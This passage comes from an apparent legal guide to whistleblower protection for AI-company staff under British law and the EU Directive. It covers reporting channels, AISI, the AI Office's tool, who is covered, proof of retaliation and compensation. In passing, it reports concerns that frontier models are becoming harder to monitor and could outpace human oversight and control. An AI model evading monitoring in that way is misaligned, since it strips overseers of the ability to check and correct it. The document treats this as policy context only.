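| 43C | Her employer, or someone else responsible for the problem | Nothing more for the employer; for someone else, a reasonable belief that the problem is mainly theirs |
| 43D | A legal adviser | She must be seeking legal advice |
| 43E | A minister | She must work for a public body of the right kind |
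| 43F | A prescribed person | A reasonable belief that the matter is within that person's remit and that what she says is substantially true |
| 43G | Anyone else, including the press | The same belief in its truth, no personal gain, one of three further conditions, and a reasonable decision to disclose |
| 43H | Anyone else, if the failure is exceptionally serious | The same belief in its truth, no personal gain, and a reasonable decision to disclose |

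The London engineer can write to her managers about a colleague's test result before checking it, as long as she reasonably believes that it tends to show a danger. To tell a regulator, she must also reasonably believe that the result is substantially true, so she would be wise to rerun the test first if she can.

Section 43C lets an employee of an outside testing firm tell the developer about a dangerous model, because she can reasonably believe that the developer is responsible for it.

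Section 43C also covers a worker who reports to an outsider, such as a hotline company, through a procedure her employer has authorised. The Act treats her as having told her employer. A developer could therefore name AISI as a recipient in its whistleblowing policy, which would let its staff report to AISI on the easiest terms in the Act.

A worker can show her evidence to a lawyer without having to believe it is true. AIWI advises people in AI companies to do this before reporting anything to the authorities. *Whistleblowing*, the official guidance, describes reporting to a minister as open to people who work for a government department or statutory body. An AISI tester who thought her superiors were suppressing a result might use this route, but an engineer at a private developer could not.

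### Who on the British list covers frontier AI?

A 2014 order lists the prescribed persons, and ministers amend it from time to time. The list does not appear to include a body for frontier AI as such. This reflects how Britain regulates AI. Many regulators deal with some harms from AI, but none co-ordinates the work, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

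The best fit for the engineer's memo is probably the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. Its entry on the list covers risks to the public from work activities. Training and releasing a model is work, so an engineer could reasonably believe that the HSE's remit includes a model that might help someone kill members of the public. Local authorities enforce the same safety laws in most offices and are also on the list. She should not lose protection just because she picks the wrong one, since the section 43F test for remit is what she reasonably believed.

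The HSE might have the power to act. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to avoid exposing the public to risks to their health or safety, as far as is reasonably practicable. In R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum (1993), a case about legionella bacteria in a museum's cooling system, the Court of Appeal held that a possibility of danger was enough to count as a risk. Inspectors can also prohibit an activity that involves a risk of serious personal injury. If section 3 applies to the release of an AI model, a 2% chance of mass casualties is plainly a risk, and the engineer could use the legal-obligation ground as well as the health or safety ground.

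This argument seems untested. The HSE might well decline to investigate, because a stranger's misuse of a chatbot is very unlike its usual work. But her protection depends on what she reasonably believed when she reported the danger, not on how the HSE responds.

Other recipients suit narrower problems. The Information Commissioner can receive a report that a developer trained a model on patients' records without permission. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, which applies to some chatbots, so it is a natural recipient for reports that a chatbot shows users illegal content. Neither regulator is an obvious place to report a model that gives useful advice on biological weapons.

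Members of the House of Commons are also prescribed persons, and they can receive a disclosure on any subject for which someone else on the list is prescribed. An engineer who tells her MP about a danger to the public can therefore rely on the HSE's broad entry. Because the list refers to members, not committees, it is better for her to write to a named MP than to a committee's office.

### Telling AISI

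AISI does not appear to be on the list of prescribed persons. It describes itself as a research organisation within a government department, on the page that carries de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). An engineer might easily assume that the government's AI safety experts are an approved recipient. Under section 43F, a worker can keep protection despite a reasonable mistake about a prescribed person's remit, but not despite a mistake about whether the recipient is a prescribed person.

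Unless her employer's policy authorises reports to AISI, she would have to rely on section 43G or 43H, as if she had gone to a newspaper. She should still have a reasonable case under 43G, because she has already told her managers substantially the same thing, which meets one of its three conditions. A tribunal must also consider who received the information, and telling government specialists is much easier to justify than telling a journalist. Her colleague who goes to AISI without telling anyone at the company is in a weaker position.

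Ministers could add AISI to the list of prescribed persons by order, without a new Act of Parliament. AISI's lack of regulatory powers need not prevent this, since individual MPs are on the list and have no such powers either.

The London engineer has a similar problem if she wants to tell the EU's AI Office that her company has broken the AI Act. The information can qualify for protection under British law, but the recipient must qualify too, and the AI Office does not appear to be on the British list. The Directive won't usually help her, because she works in London under British law. She could instead tell the HSE if the breach endangers the public, or use section 43G. The British list can include EU bodies (the government's guidance mentions the European Securities and Markets Authority), so ministers could add the AI Office.

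### Inside or outside the company in the EU

The Directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to set up an internal reporting channel. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up diligently and, within three months of the acknowledgement, tell the whistleblower what it has done or plans to do. Britain has no general duty of this kind. An AI company with 40 staff may also fall outside the EU requirement, although its employees can still report to the authorities.

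Article 7 requires governments to encourage people to report internally first, if the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation. But Article 10 lets the engineer go straight to an external authority without explaining why he skipped his managers. That may matter if he expects them to lock him out of the test results as soon as he complains.

National authorities in the EU must normally acknowledge external reports within seven days, follow them up, and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. Most British prescribed persons have a weaker duty to publish annual figures on how many disclosures they received and how many led to further action. MPs and ministers are exempt from this duty, according to *Whistleblowing*. An engineer who reports to a British regulator could therefore be fully protected but never learn what happened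 to the report.

The AI Office is part of the Commission, not a national authority, so people who report to it rely on Article 6(4) for protection. That article protects people who report breaches within the Directive's scope to EU institutions, bodies, offices or agencies on the same conditions as people who report externally to national authorities. National whistleblower law still has to provide the remedy if the company retaliates.

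The right authority depends on which rule the report concerns. The AI Office handles general-purpose models and certain AI systems, while national authorities enforce much of the rest of the AI Act. For example, an engineer whose company skipped adversarial testing of a frontier model should go to the AI Office, but a worker reporting a dangerous AI component in a lift will usually need to go to a national authority.

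### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office launched an online tool for whistleblowers on 24 November 2025. It is open to people with a professional connection to a provider, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, according to eucrim. They can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. Staff can then ask them questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are.

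The AI Office promises to:

- confirm receipt within seven working days
- say within 14 working days whether it is competent to handle the case
- give feedback on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases

According to AIWI, three members of staff receive the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI considers the tool stronger than earlier EU-level channels because the AI Office voluntarily accepted the confidentiality standards that the Directive sets for national authorities. AIWI advised on the wording of the tool's policies, so it is not a neutral judge, and it acknowledged that it could not verify how well the protections work in practice.

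The whistleblower tool is easy to confuse with two other channels. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes a complaint tool, which any person or organisation can use, and a channel for companies that build products on somebody else's general-purpose model. An engineer at one of those companies who learns of a breach through his work might have to choose between the whistleblower tool and the channel meant for his employer. The whistleblower tool is the one designed to keep his identity from the company he is reporting.

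For just over eight months, from the tool's launch until 2 August 2026, people who used it to report AI Act infringements were not automatically protected from retaliation. They had to rely mainly on confidentiality unless their report also concerned one of the older rules.

Confidentiality works much less well when only a few people know about a problem than when hundreds do, so legal protection matters most when there are few suspects. In the engineer's case, two people wrote the memo and only a few managers read it. If the AI Office asks the company about the test described in that memo, the managers may quickly guess who reported it. They could also guess wrongly and punish the colleague who kept quiet.

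People outside the EU can use the tool too, but they do not get the EU's protection from retaliation. A researcher in California might still prefer the tool to a domestic channel because the AI Office has specialist staff and can question her company.

### Going to the press

Under section 43G, the London engineer can tell a journalist if she meets one of three conditions. The first is that she has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing. The second is that she reasonably believes her employer will subject her to a detriment if she tells it or a prescribed person. The third is that there is no prescribed person for the matter and she reasonably believes that somebody would conceal or destroy the evidence if she told her employer. Because its entry is broad, the HSE may count as a prescribed person for the matter, which would rule out the third condition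 even if the HSE has never investigated an AI model.

Her decision must also be reasonable in all the circumstances. A tribunal considers who received the information, how serious the danger is, whether it is continuing, what the employer did after any earlier warning, and whether the disclosure breached a duty of confidence that the employer owed to someone else. If she told her managers on Friday afternoon and a newspaper that evening, she has technically met the first condition but will struggle to show that she gave her managers a fair chance to act. Going to the newspaper so quickly looks far more reasonable if they plan to release the model on Monday.

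Section 43H does not require any of the three conditions, but the failure must be exceptionally serious. The Act does not define "exceptionally serious", and *Whistleblowing* leaves it to tribunals to decide case by case. Thousands of deaths would surely qualify, but the engineer is reporting a 2% chance of them. The section also requires that the failure be exceptionally serious, not just that she reasonably believe it is, which could leave her unprotected if the tribunal thinks the danger was smaller than she did. She should treat 43H as a fallback and tell her managers first if there is time.

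The EU engineer can go public under Article 15 of the Directive if he has reported to an authority, with or without telling his employer first, and the authority took no appropriate action within the time allowed. He usually has to wait three months, and companies can train, release and replace an AI model in little more than that.

He does not have to wait if he has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may constitute an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". Article 15 gives an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage as examples. He also does not have to wait if he reasonably believes that an external report would bring retaliation, or would have little prospect of success in the particular circumstances, for example because the authority may be colluding with the company.

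The example of irreversible damage fits the publication of a model's weights well, because a company cannot get them back once anyone may have copied them. If an engineer learns on Thursday that his company will publish a dangerous model's weights on Friday without the safety work that the AI Act requires, a court could easily accept that the danger was imminent.

The Directive's test for public disclosure is easier to meet than section 43H because the engineer only needs to reasonably believe that the breach "may" constitute a danger. The Directive also has no rule against personal gain, while a London engineer who sold her story to a newspaper would lose protection under both 43G and 43H. But the Directive still requires a breach, even when a catastrophe is imminent.

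### What the AI Office can do with a report

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, request access to models and evaluate them, and the Commission can fine providers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible had 36 people. It oversees companies that employ thousands and release new models every few months. This makes whistleblowers more valuable, since an engineer who tells the unit which test to ask for can save it weeks of searching. But a good report may have to wait until staff are free to handle it.

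The AI Office sent providers of general-purpose models its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes this as a change from the very cooperative supervision before it. Mätzler's law firm represents providers, so it has seen both stages from the companies' side.

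A whistleblower can also report a company's answers to these requests if they are incorrect, incomplete or misleading, because the AI Act allows fines for such answers. If the engineer's company told the AI Office that outside evaluators had tested its model, and he knows they hadn't, he can report the false answer even if the model turns out to be safe.

By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

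No British body can require as much, but these are still only questions. Several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and some researchers urged EU leaders in an open letter to follow them up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The signatories also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for more capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, which few people other than insiders can check now.

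### What AISI can do with one

AISI would probably understand the engineer's memo better than most regulators would. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models "in voluntary collaboration" with their developers, the minister Narayan (2025) told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models.

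Suppose both institutions receive the same memo and the company refuses to discuss it. The AI Office can demand the test results, and the company risks a fine if it doesn't comply. AISI can ask again, test a public version of the model, or warn ministers. Asking may also jeopardize AISI's access to the next model, which depends on the company's goodwill.

A whistleblower's evidence might influence policy through AISI, even though AISI could not stop a release. On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham by letter that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He read parts of the letter to MPs the next day.

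AISI has one advantage in that it can look into a danger even if no rule has been broken. The AI Office may welcome information about lawful dangers, but it can fine providers only under the AI Act. If the EU engineer's managers complied fully with the Act and accepted the remaining risk, the AI Office may have little to enforce.

### What former employees told Parliament

On 13 October 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former staff of frontier developers. Its page for the session, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), lists former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler on the first panel. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta followed, then AISI's director and senior officials.

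Kokotajlo called the industry's tolerance of risk "catastrophically high" (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). He said he had felt pressure to "mince" his words "a bit" in public, and alleged that OpenAI had blocked publication of some internal research and forecasts. Adler described resistance inside the company to calling its technology "dangerous", but accepted that the culture may have changed since he left in late 2024.

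The London engineer's memo is the best evidence that she believed there was a danger, so her case will be harder to prove at a tribunal if colleagues persuade her to replace that word with "residual risk" or "area for further work". The test results can still be enough to prove her case, but only if the memo includes or refers to them.

Witnesses before a parliamentary committee have protection that does not depend on PIDA. Under Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689, courts may not question proceedings in Parliament, so a company can't successfully sue witnesses for what they told the committee. The Witnesses (Public Inquiries) Protection Act 1892 makes it a crime to punish or threaten a witness for giving evidence to a committee, unless the witness gave it in bad faith. A court that convicts the offender can also award the witness compensation for lost wages or a lost job. The House of Commons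 can treat the same conduct as contempt.

This protection doesn't require the witness to show a likely danger or a breach. But it covers only witnesses, which usually means people the committee has invited or whose written evidence it has accepted, and it doesn't extend to repeating the same allegations to reporters outside the proceedings. British prosecutors may also have trouble prosecuting a company that retaliates in California. The Bill of Rights can also obstruct a whistleblower's own claim, because a tribunal might have to examine his testimony to decide whether he reasonably believed it.

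Committees cannot always get the evidence themselves. In December 2026 the chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for an unredacted report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. Anthropic declined because the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), a letter dated 4 December, Byrne asked again for a confidential copy, this time by 11 December. To be protected, an employee who sent him the redacted material would need to show that it contained a qualifying disclosure, and the committee's request would not itself make it one.

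### The tenth gap and plans for a British AI law

The committee opened a long-term inquiry with the hearing on 13 October and announced it the next day. Byrne said in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when it would act. In September, the chair of the Commons science committee had already asked the AI minister, in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In 2024, the government had said it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models.

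The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November 2026. The report found that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, and identified ten gaps. The tenth is "Insufficient protection for whistleblowers". Others include no legal power to obtain access to models, weak controls on internal deployment, no mandatory incident reporting, and no power to halt deployment.

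Filling some of the other nine gaps might help whistleblowers as much as changing PIDA would. The committee suggests, for example, a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. If Parliament imposed one, the London engineer could report a breach of it under the legal-obligation ground, and might avoid the argument over whether a 2% chance makes danger "likely". A regulator enforcing that duty would also be an obvious addition to the list of prescribed persons. Workers in Britain could then report a danger as a breach of the law, as they can in the EU, and would still be protected when reporting dangers that no rule forbids.

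Byrne put the committee's concerns to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November and published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification, and AI as a force for good. Under the transparency principle, developers would have to be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly. Under the verification principle, independent experts would check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies.

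None of the four principles mentions whistleblowers, although an employee may be the only person who can rapidly report an incident that a company is hiding from the government. Burnham presented the principles as the start of an international conversation before Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, not as a bill. Governments normally reply to a committee's report within two months, so a formal answer on the tenth gap should come in January 2027, the same month the consultation on whistleblowing law closes.

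## Who is protected from retaliation, and how a claim is won

Each law protects only certain people, so an engineer can send the right information to the right body and still have no claim. PIDA protects workers and a few groups that Parliament has added. The Directive protects people who learned of a breach through their work, and Article 4 lists groups that every member state must include.

| Person | PIDA | The Directive |
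|---|---|---|
| Employee or former employee | Yes | Yes |
| Agency worker | Yes, often against the company where she works as well as the agency | Yes |
| Freelancer | Only if the developer is not simply a client of her business | Yes |
| Board member | Only if she is also a worker | Yes |
| Shareholder | Only if she is also a worker | Yes |
| Unpaid volunteer | Usually not | Yes |
| Job applicant | Not outside the health service | Yes, for information learned while applying |
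| Colleague who helps the whistleblower | Only if she makes a disclosure herself | Yes |

BCLP's *Can only workers be whistleblowers?* (2026) explains that a worker is an employee or anyone else who has contracted to do work personally, unless the other party is a client or customer of that person's own business. The courts have sometimes interpreted this definition broadly. In Clyde & Co v Bates van Winkelhof (2014), the Supreme Court held that a partner in a law firm was a worker. She had reported that the head of an associated firm in Tanzania had admitted paying bribes.

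Job applicants have much less protection. In *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* (2025), summarised by Employment Cases Update, Ms Sullivan had applied unsuccessfully for posts with the council. She made a disclosure about a member of the interview panel, but the law reporter ICLR describes the disclosure as unconnected with the interview or the council. The council rejected her complaint about the interviews and refused her a further review, and she claimed that this refusal was punishment for the disclosure. The Court of Appeal ruled against her in April 2025, holding that an applicant is not in a comparable position to a worker and that human rights law did not require Parliament to treat them alike.

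This gap matters in an industry with few employers. Suppose an engineer reports a danger at one AI company and then applies to another. If the second company rejects her because of the report, she has no claim under PIDA. If it hires her and later dismisses her because of the report, she does have a claim, because PIDA protects workers for disclosures they made before starting the job.

The Directive protects former workers, as well as job applicants who disclose information they acquired during recruitment, such as an alarming test result in an interview exercise. It lists blacklisting under an industry-wide agreement, even an informal one, as a form of retaliation. A single company that quietly decides not to hire a known whistleblower is a harder case, since there may be no such agreement.

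The Directive and PIDA also treat helpers differently. Suppose a third colleague reran the tests for the two engineers but did not sign their memo. The Directive calls him a facilitator and protects him. Facilitators must be natural persons, as Koivula and Koch point out, so a charity that advises the engineer does not qualify. The Directive also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work because of their connection with the whistleblower, which should help if the managers punish the wrong member of the team. PIDA protects a worker who "has made" a protected disclosure, so the colleague in London has no claim unless he made a protected disclosure himself.

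### Outside testers and unpaid red-teamers

Developers often ask outsiders to look for dangers in their models. If an evaluation company employs a tester in London, PIDA protects her against that company. But the developer has more reason to retaliate, and could cancel the contract or ask the company to take her off the project.

She can claim against the developer only if it also counts as her employer. Under section 43K, reproduced in *Extension of meaning of “worker” etc. for Part IVA* (2014), this can happen when someone else supplies a worker and the organisation she works for largely sets her terms. In Employment Cases Update's *McTigue v University Hospital Bristol NHS Foundation Trust*, an agency employed a nurse and sent her to a hospital trust. The appeal tribunal held that the trust could be her employer for this purpose even if the agency had also set some of the terms. A tester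 who spends a year in the developer's office, on hours and duties the developer largely decides, could make the same argument. The argument would not help a tester who stays in her own company's office and works on its terms.

The Directive deals with this problem more directly. It covers people who work under the direction of contractors and suppliers, and it counts cancelling a services contract early as retaliation. It also protects companies that the whistleblower owns or works for. A two-person evaluation company could have its own claim if a developer dropped it because one of the two people had reported a breach.

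Whether a freelance tester in Britain is protected depends on her working arrangements. Section 43K covers some contractors who work in a place the hiring company does not control, even if their contract lets them send a substitute. It does not cover contractors who run their own business and have the hiring company as a client or customer. A tester who works from home for one developer might qualify, but one who markets her services to five developers probably would not.

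Some red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) are unpaid. The nearest British authority seems to be the Employment Tribunal's *Dr N MacLennan v The British Psychological Society* (2026), which concerned a charity trustee, Nigel MacLennan, who was the society's unpaid president-elect. He reported allegations about the society to the Charity Commission, and the society expelled him in May 2021. The tribunal found that he had no contract and so was not a worker. In 2024 the appeal tribunal told the tribunal to reconsider whether human rights law required protection anyway, because the lack of pay did not settle the matter.

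In February 2026 the tribunal ruled against MacLennan again. According to Bates Wells' *Charity trustees as whistleblowers*, the judge thought that a trustee's role was to govern the charity, not to work under its direction, and that a trustee could not lose their livelihood by being dismissed. The judge also accepted that excluding trustees avoided conflicts of interest and protected charities' money. The ruling does not bind other tribunals, and MacLennan has said he will appeal.

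Those reasons apply only partly to a red-teamer. He has no salary to lose either, and the worst the developer can do may be to cut off his access to the model. But he does not govern the company or look after its finances, so the argument about conflicts of interest does not apply. The appeal tribunal also considered how likely a person is to come across wrongdoing, and the purpose of red-teaming is to find dangers. He could therefore argue that he is protected, but he would be unwise to rely on it.

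The Directive explicitly protects volunteers and unpaid trainees, so it should also protect a red-teamer whom a developer has invited to attack an unreleased model. It probably does not protect a hobbyist who gets past a public chatbot's filters, because he did not learn about the problem through work.

In Britain, section 43K also covers trainees who get work experience through a training programme, but not through a course that a university or school runs. If an independent AI safety programme places a fellow with a developer, the fellow may therefore have protection that a student on a university placement lacks, unless the student has a contract that makes her a worker.

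### London, Dublin and San Francisco

Where an engineer normally works usually determines which law applies, even when engineers in London, Dublin and San Francisco do the same job for the same American group.

British courts ask whether the job has a strong enough connection with Great Britain, a test they developed in Lawson v Serco (2006) and Ravat v Halliburton (2012). Someone who normally works in London passes easily. The 1996 Act applies whatever law governs her contract, so a clause choosing Californian law makes no difference. She would probably keep her British protection during a six-month posting to San Francisco, but a colleague based there would not gain it by visiting London for a week.

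The Dublin engineer can rely on the Irish statute, which also covers disclosures about dangers that break no law. The San Francisco engineer can normally rely only on American law. California's SB 53 protects some employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes these risks as foreseeable and material risks that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage. SB 53 also specifies how the catastrophe must come about, a requirement Ganz and Koch would prefer to leave out.

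Koivula and Koch think that the Directive covers people who work in the EU under a non-EU contract, and also people who work outside it under an EU employment contract. The first claim is fairly safe, but the second is less certain because the Directive works through national laws. A court would have to decide whether its country's law covered an engineer in California, so an American who reports to the AI Office can't be sure of protection.

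For the London engineer, the retaliation may come from a manager in San Francisco. British law lets a worker sue both her employer and any colleagues who retaliate against her. But in Foreign and Commonwealth Office v Bamieh (2019), the Court of Appeal held that a tribunal could not hear a British prosecutor's claims against colleagues who worked with her in Kosovo. Even if the engineer cannot sue the manager, she can still sue the British company that employs her, though she may face technical objections. A whistleblower interviewed for Grant Thornton's *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025) had raised concerns with a line manager overseas, and the British employer argued that the concerns did not qualify for protection because the whistleblower had raised them outside the UK.

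### Why did the employer act?

Under section 103A of the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employee wins a whistleblowing dismissal claim only if her disclosure was the sole or principal reason for the dismissal.

The leading case on proof is Kuzel v Roche (2008). Dr Kuzel, who worked in regulatory affairs for the drug company Roche, said it had dismissed her for raising concerns about compliance. Roche said working relationships had broken down. The tribunal rejected both explanations and found that her manager had simply lost his temper. The Court of Appeal held that an employee in her position must produce some evidence that her disclosure was the reason for the dismissal, and that the employer must then prove its own reason. If the employer fails, the tribunal does not have to accept the employee's explanation. Kuzel therefore lost her whistleblowing claim, although she won one for ordinary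 unfair dismissal.

An employee with less than two years' service, the minimum for an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, is worse off. She can still bring a whistleblowing claim, which needs no minimum service, but she must prove the reason for her dismissal herself. The two-year minimum excludes many people in a fast-growing industry from ordinary claims. Under the Employment Rights Act 2025, it is due to fall to six months on 1 January 2027.

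Companies rarely write down that they are dismissing someone for whistleblowing, and the person who signs the letter may believe the official reason, as happened in Royal Mail v Jhuti (2019). Kamal Jhuti told her line manager that a colleague was breaking the rules on customer incentives, and he responded by falsely portraying her performance as poor. Another manager believed this and dismissed her. The Supreme Court held that if someone above the employee hides the real reason behind an invented one, the hidden reason counts as the reason for the dismissal. If a director in San Francisco invents a performance problem and the London office, believing it, dismisses an engineer, the engineer can rely on Jhuti.

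A worker faces an easier test for detriments short of dismissal, such as a lost promotion or a bad review. In Fecitt v NHS Manchester (2011), the Court of Appeal held that the disclosure need only have materially influenced the employer, meaning more than trivially. The employer must also show why it acted. The nurses still lost. They had reported that a colleague exaggerated his qualifications, other staff turned on them, and the employer moved two of them to other work. The tribunal accepted that the employer did this to repair a dysfunctional workplace and not because of their report.

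If a company ends the contract of a worker who is not an employee, such as a freelancer, the law treats that as a detriment, so the easier test applies. The harder test applies to an employee's unfair dismissal claim. But in Timis v Osipov (2018), the Court of Appeal let an employee use the detriment test to sue the individual directors behind his dismissal. In Rice v Wicked Vision (2025), it accepted that the employer can be liable for what such individuals do. The engineer's lawyer would therefore plead the dismissal both as an unfair dismissal and as a detriment.

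An employer can also argue that it objected to the worker's behaviour, not her disclosure. In Kong v Gulf International Bank (2022), an internal auditor raised concerns about a legal document and questioned the awareness of the lawyer responsible for it. The Court of Appeal accepted that the bank dismissed her for criticising the lawyer, not for her disclosure. An engineer is safer writing "the filters failed in 40 of 100 attempts" than "the head of safety doesn't understand his job", even if both are true.

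### The Directive presumes retaliation

Under Article 21(5) of the Directive, the EU engineer must establish that he made a report and suffered a detriment. The court then presumes that the detriment was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". The same rule applies to dismissals and lesser detriments.

The preamble goes further and says the employer should have to show that its action was "not linked in any way" to the report. On that reading, the engineer would win if the report had even a minor influence on the employer's action. The article itself could allow an employer to win if it had a reason that would have justified the dismissal anyway. National courts may disagree about which reading to follow.

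He must still show that his report met the Directive's conditions before the presumption applies, so it does not help him if he reported a lawful danger. An anonymous report can also weaken his case, because the company may be able to prove that nobody there knew he had made it. But the presumption does not expire. Ganz and Koch recommend that American AI laws presume retaliation when an employer acts within 90 days of a report, which might encourage employers to wait until that period ends.

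### One redundancy under both laws

Suppose an engineer reports a danger in March, and the report qualifies under both laws. In April her manager gives her a low performance score, with the note "strong technically, alarmist about release". In June the company cuts the five lowest scorers in her team of 40, and she ranks 38th and loses her job.

If she would have ranked 20th without the memo, she should win in London. The company may really have needed to cut five jobs, but under the 1996 Act it also matters why the company selected her, and the memo was the main reason. Her colleague in the EU should win too, because the company cannot justify the score.

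Suppose instead that she would have ranked 37th anyway, so the memo lowered her rank by one place but did not cause her dismissal. Her claim under section 103A probably fails, though she can still claim for the low score as a detriment, since the memo had more than a trivial influence on it. Under the Directive, the outcome depends on how the disagreement about the presumption is resolved. The company would argue that her colleague's weak results were a proper reason to select him, and he would cite the note to argue that the decision was linked to his report.

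The Directive's rule on proof helps the whistleblower most when the evidence is poor. If the manager has left, nobody can find the note, and the company cannot explain the score, a London tribunal may infer that the memo was the reason. But it may also decide, as in Kuzel, that the manager just disliked her. In the EU, the company should lose on the same facts because it has no justification to prove. Even if it proved that the manager had lost their temper, that would hardly be a duly justified ground.

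### Money, jobs and interim relief

British law sets no upper limit on compensation for whistleblowing claims. Grant Thornton cites awards ranging from £100,000 to over £1 million. Awards for ordinary unfair dismissal are capped, so an engineer on a high salary has had a strong reason to prove that she was dismissed for whistleblowing. That cap is due to be removed on 1 January 2027, after which the reason for her dismissal will matter less to how much compensation she can receive.

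The tribunal can compensate a worker for hurt feelings caused by a detriment, but not for those caused by dismissal. It can also cut the award by up to 25% if she did not make the disclosure in good faith. A worker who made the disclosure out of anger about a bonus may therefore receive less, although that motive no longer defeats her claim. The tribunal can order the company to take her back, but if the company refuses, it only has to pay her more.

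Interim relief can matter more than the final award, because few people can wait years for their wages. If the tribunal grants it and the company won't take the engineer back, the company must keep paying her until the case ends, and she keeps that money even if she loses. But she must show that her claim is likely to succeed, and tribunals interpret "likely" strictly. Only dismissed employees can apply for interim relief, so it isn't available to a freelancer or someone who has lost a promotion.

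The Directive requires full compensation for the damage suffered and interim relief "in accordance with national law", which is not limited to dismissed employees. Member states must also have effective penalties for people and companies that retaliate, obstruct reports, bring vexatious proceedings against whistleblowers or reveal their identities. In Ireland, retaliation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison and a fine of up to €250,000. In Germany, it can lead to a fine of up to €50,000.

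Britain has no general penalty of this kind. A tribunal can fine an employer up to £20,000 for a breach with aggravating features, but one whistleblower told Grant Thornton that the fine was inconsequential to large companies. The maximum German fine would also be too small to matter much to a frontier developer.

"Full compensation" also varies in practice. Irish law limits the award for a whistleblowing dismissal to five years' pay, which is generous for most workers but may not fully compensate someone who has lost a large shareholding.

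### What are lost shares worth?

Neither PIDA nor the Directive mentions shares, which can be half of an AI engineer's pay. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures in which the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, 44–57% of it in equity (roughly $245,000 to $317,000). They want American laws to mention equity explicitly, although they think courts would probably already compensate workers for losing it.

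A British tribunal awards what is just and equitable for the loss the dismissal caused. Suppose the London engineer was due to receive 4,000 shares in the American parent, 1,000 a year for four years, as long as she stayed. The shares were worth $100 each when the company dismissed her and $250 by the hearing 18 months later.

The tribunal cannot assume that she would have stayed for four years. If it puts her chances of receiving the four batches at 90%, 75%, 60% and 45%, her expected loss is 2,700 shares, worth $270,000 at the old price and $675,000 at the new one. Tribunals normally take account of events up to the hearing, which favours the new price. The company could reply that she would have sold her first batch at the end of the first year, when the price was lower.

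The tribunal would then deduct what she has earned elsewhere, including shares in a new employer. If the parent is a private company, experts may disagree about the price of its shares and whether she could have found a buyer for them. Both sides would need evidence on these points. A claimant who counts only her lost salary could leave out half of her loss.

Interim relief might also help. The order keeps the contract in force for pay and "any other benefit derived from the employment", so she could argue that she should keep receiving shares until the hearing. The company would argue that its share plan requires her to be actually working there.

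### Six months to claim, seven days for interim relief

Workers used to have three months, less a day, to start a claim. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* explains that the limit is now six months if the detriment or dismissal happened on or after 1 October 2026. An engineer dismissed on 30 September had until 29 December, while one dismissed the next day has until 31 March 2027. Time spent in conciliation at Acas, which claimants normally have to try first, can extend either deadline.

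The longer limit addresses a problem whistleblowers described to Grant Thornton, that internal grievance procedures often outlasted the old deadline. One had to file a claim before the grievance had finished, and felt that this made the employer defensive when it might have put things right. But an engineer who wants interim relief still has only seven days from her dismissal to find a lawyer, gather evidence and apply, perhaps without access to her work email.

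### What happens to people who speak up

Grant Thornton did its research for the British government in late 2023, and the government published it in July 2025. The researchers reviewed 67 publications, analysed tribunal statistics, ran six focus groups and interviewed 35 people, including 14 whistleblowers. They reached no overall verdict on the law and warned that their evidence leaned towards bad experiences, because people whose employers quietly fix the problem are hard to find.

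Over the seven years to March 2021, the researchers counted 38% of whistleblowing claims as ending in the employee's favour, compared with 42% across all types of claim. But two publications they reviewed put the share of claimants who win an award after the full process at between 3% and 21%. The 38% probably includes settlements, since it covers every way a claim can end, and the engineer may settle because the terms are good or because she has run out of money.

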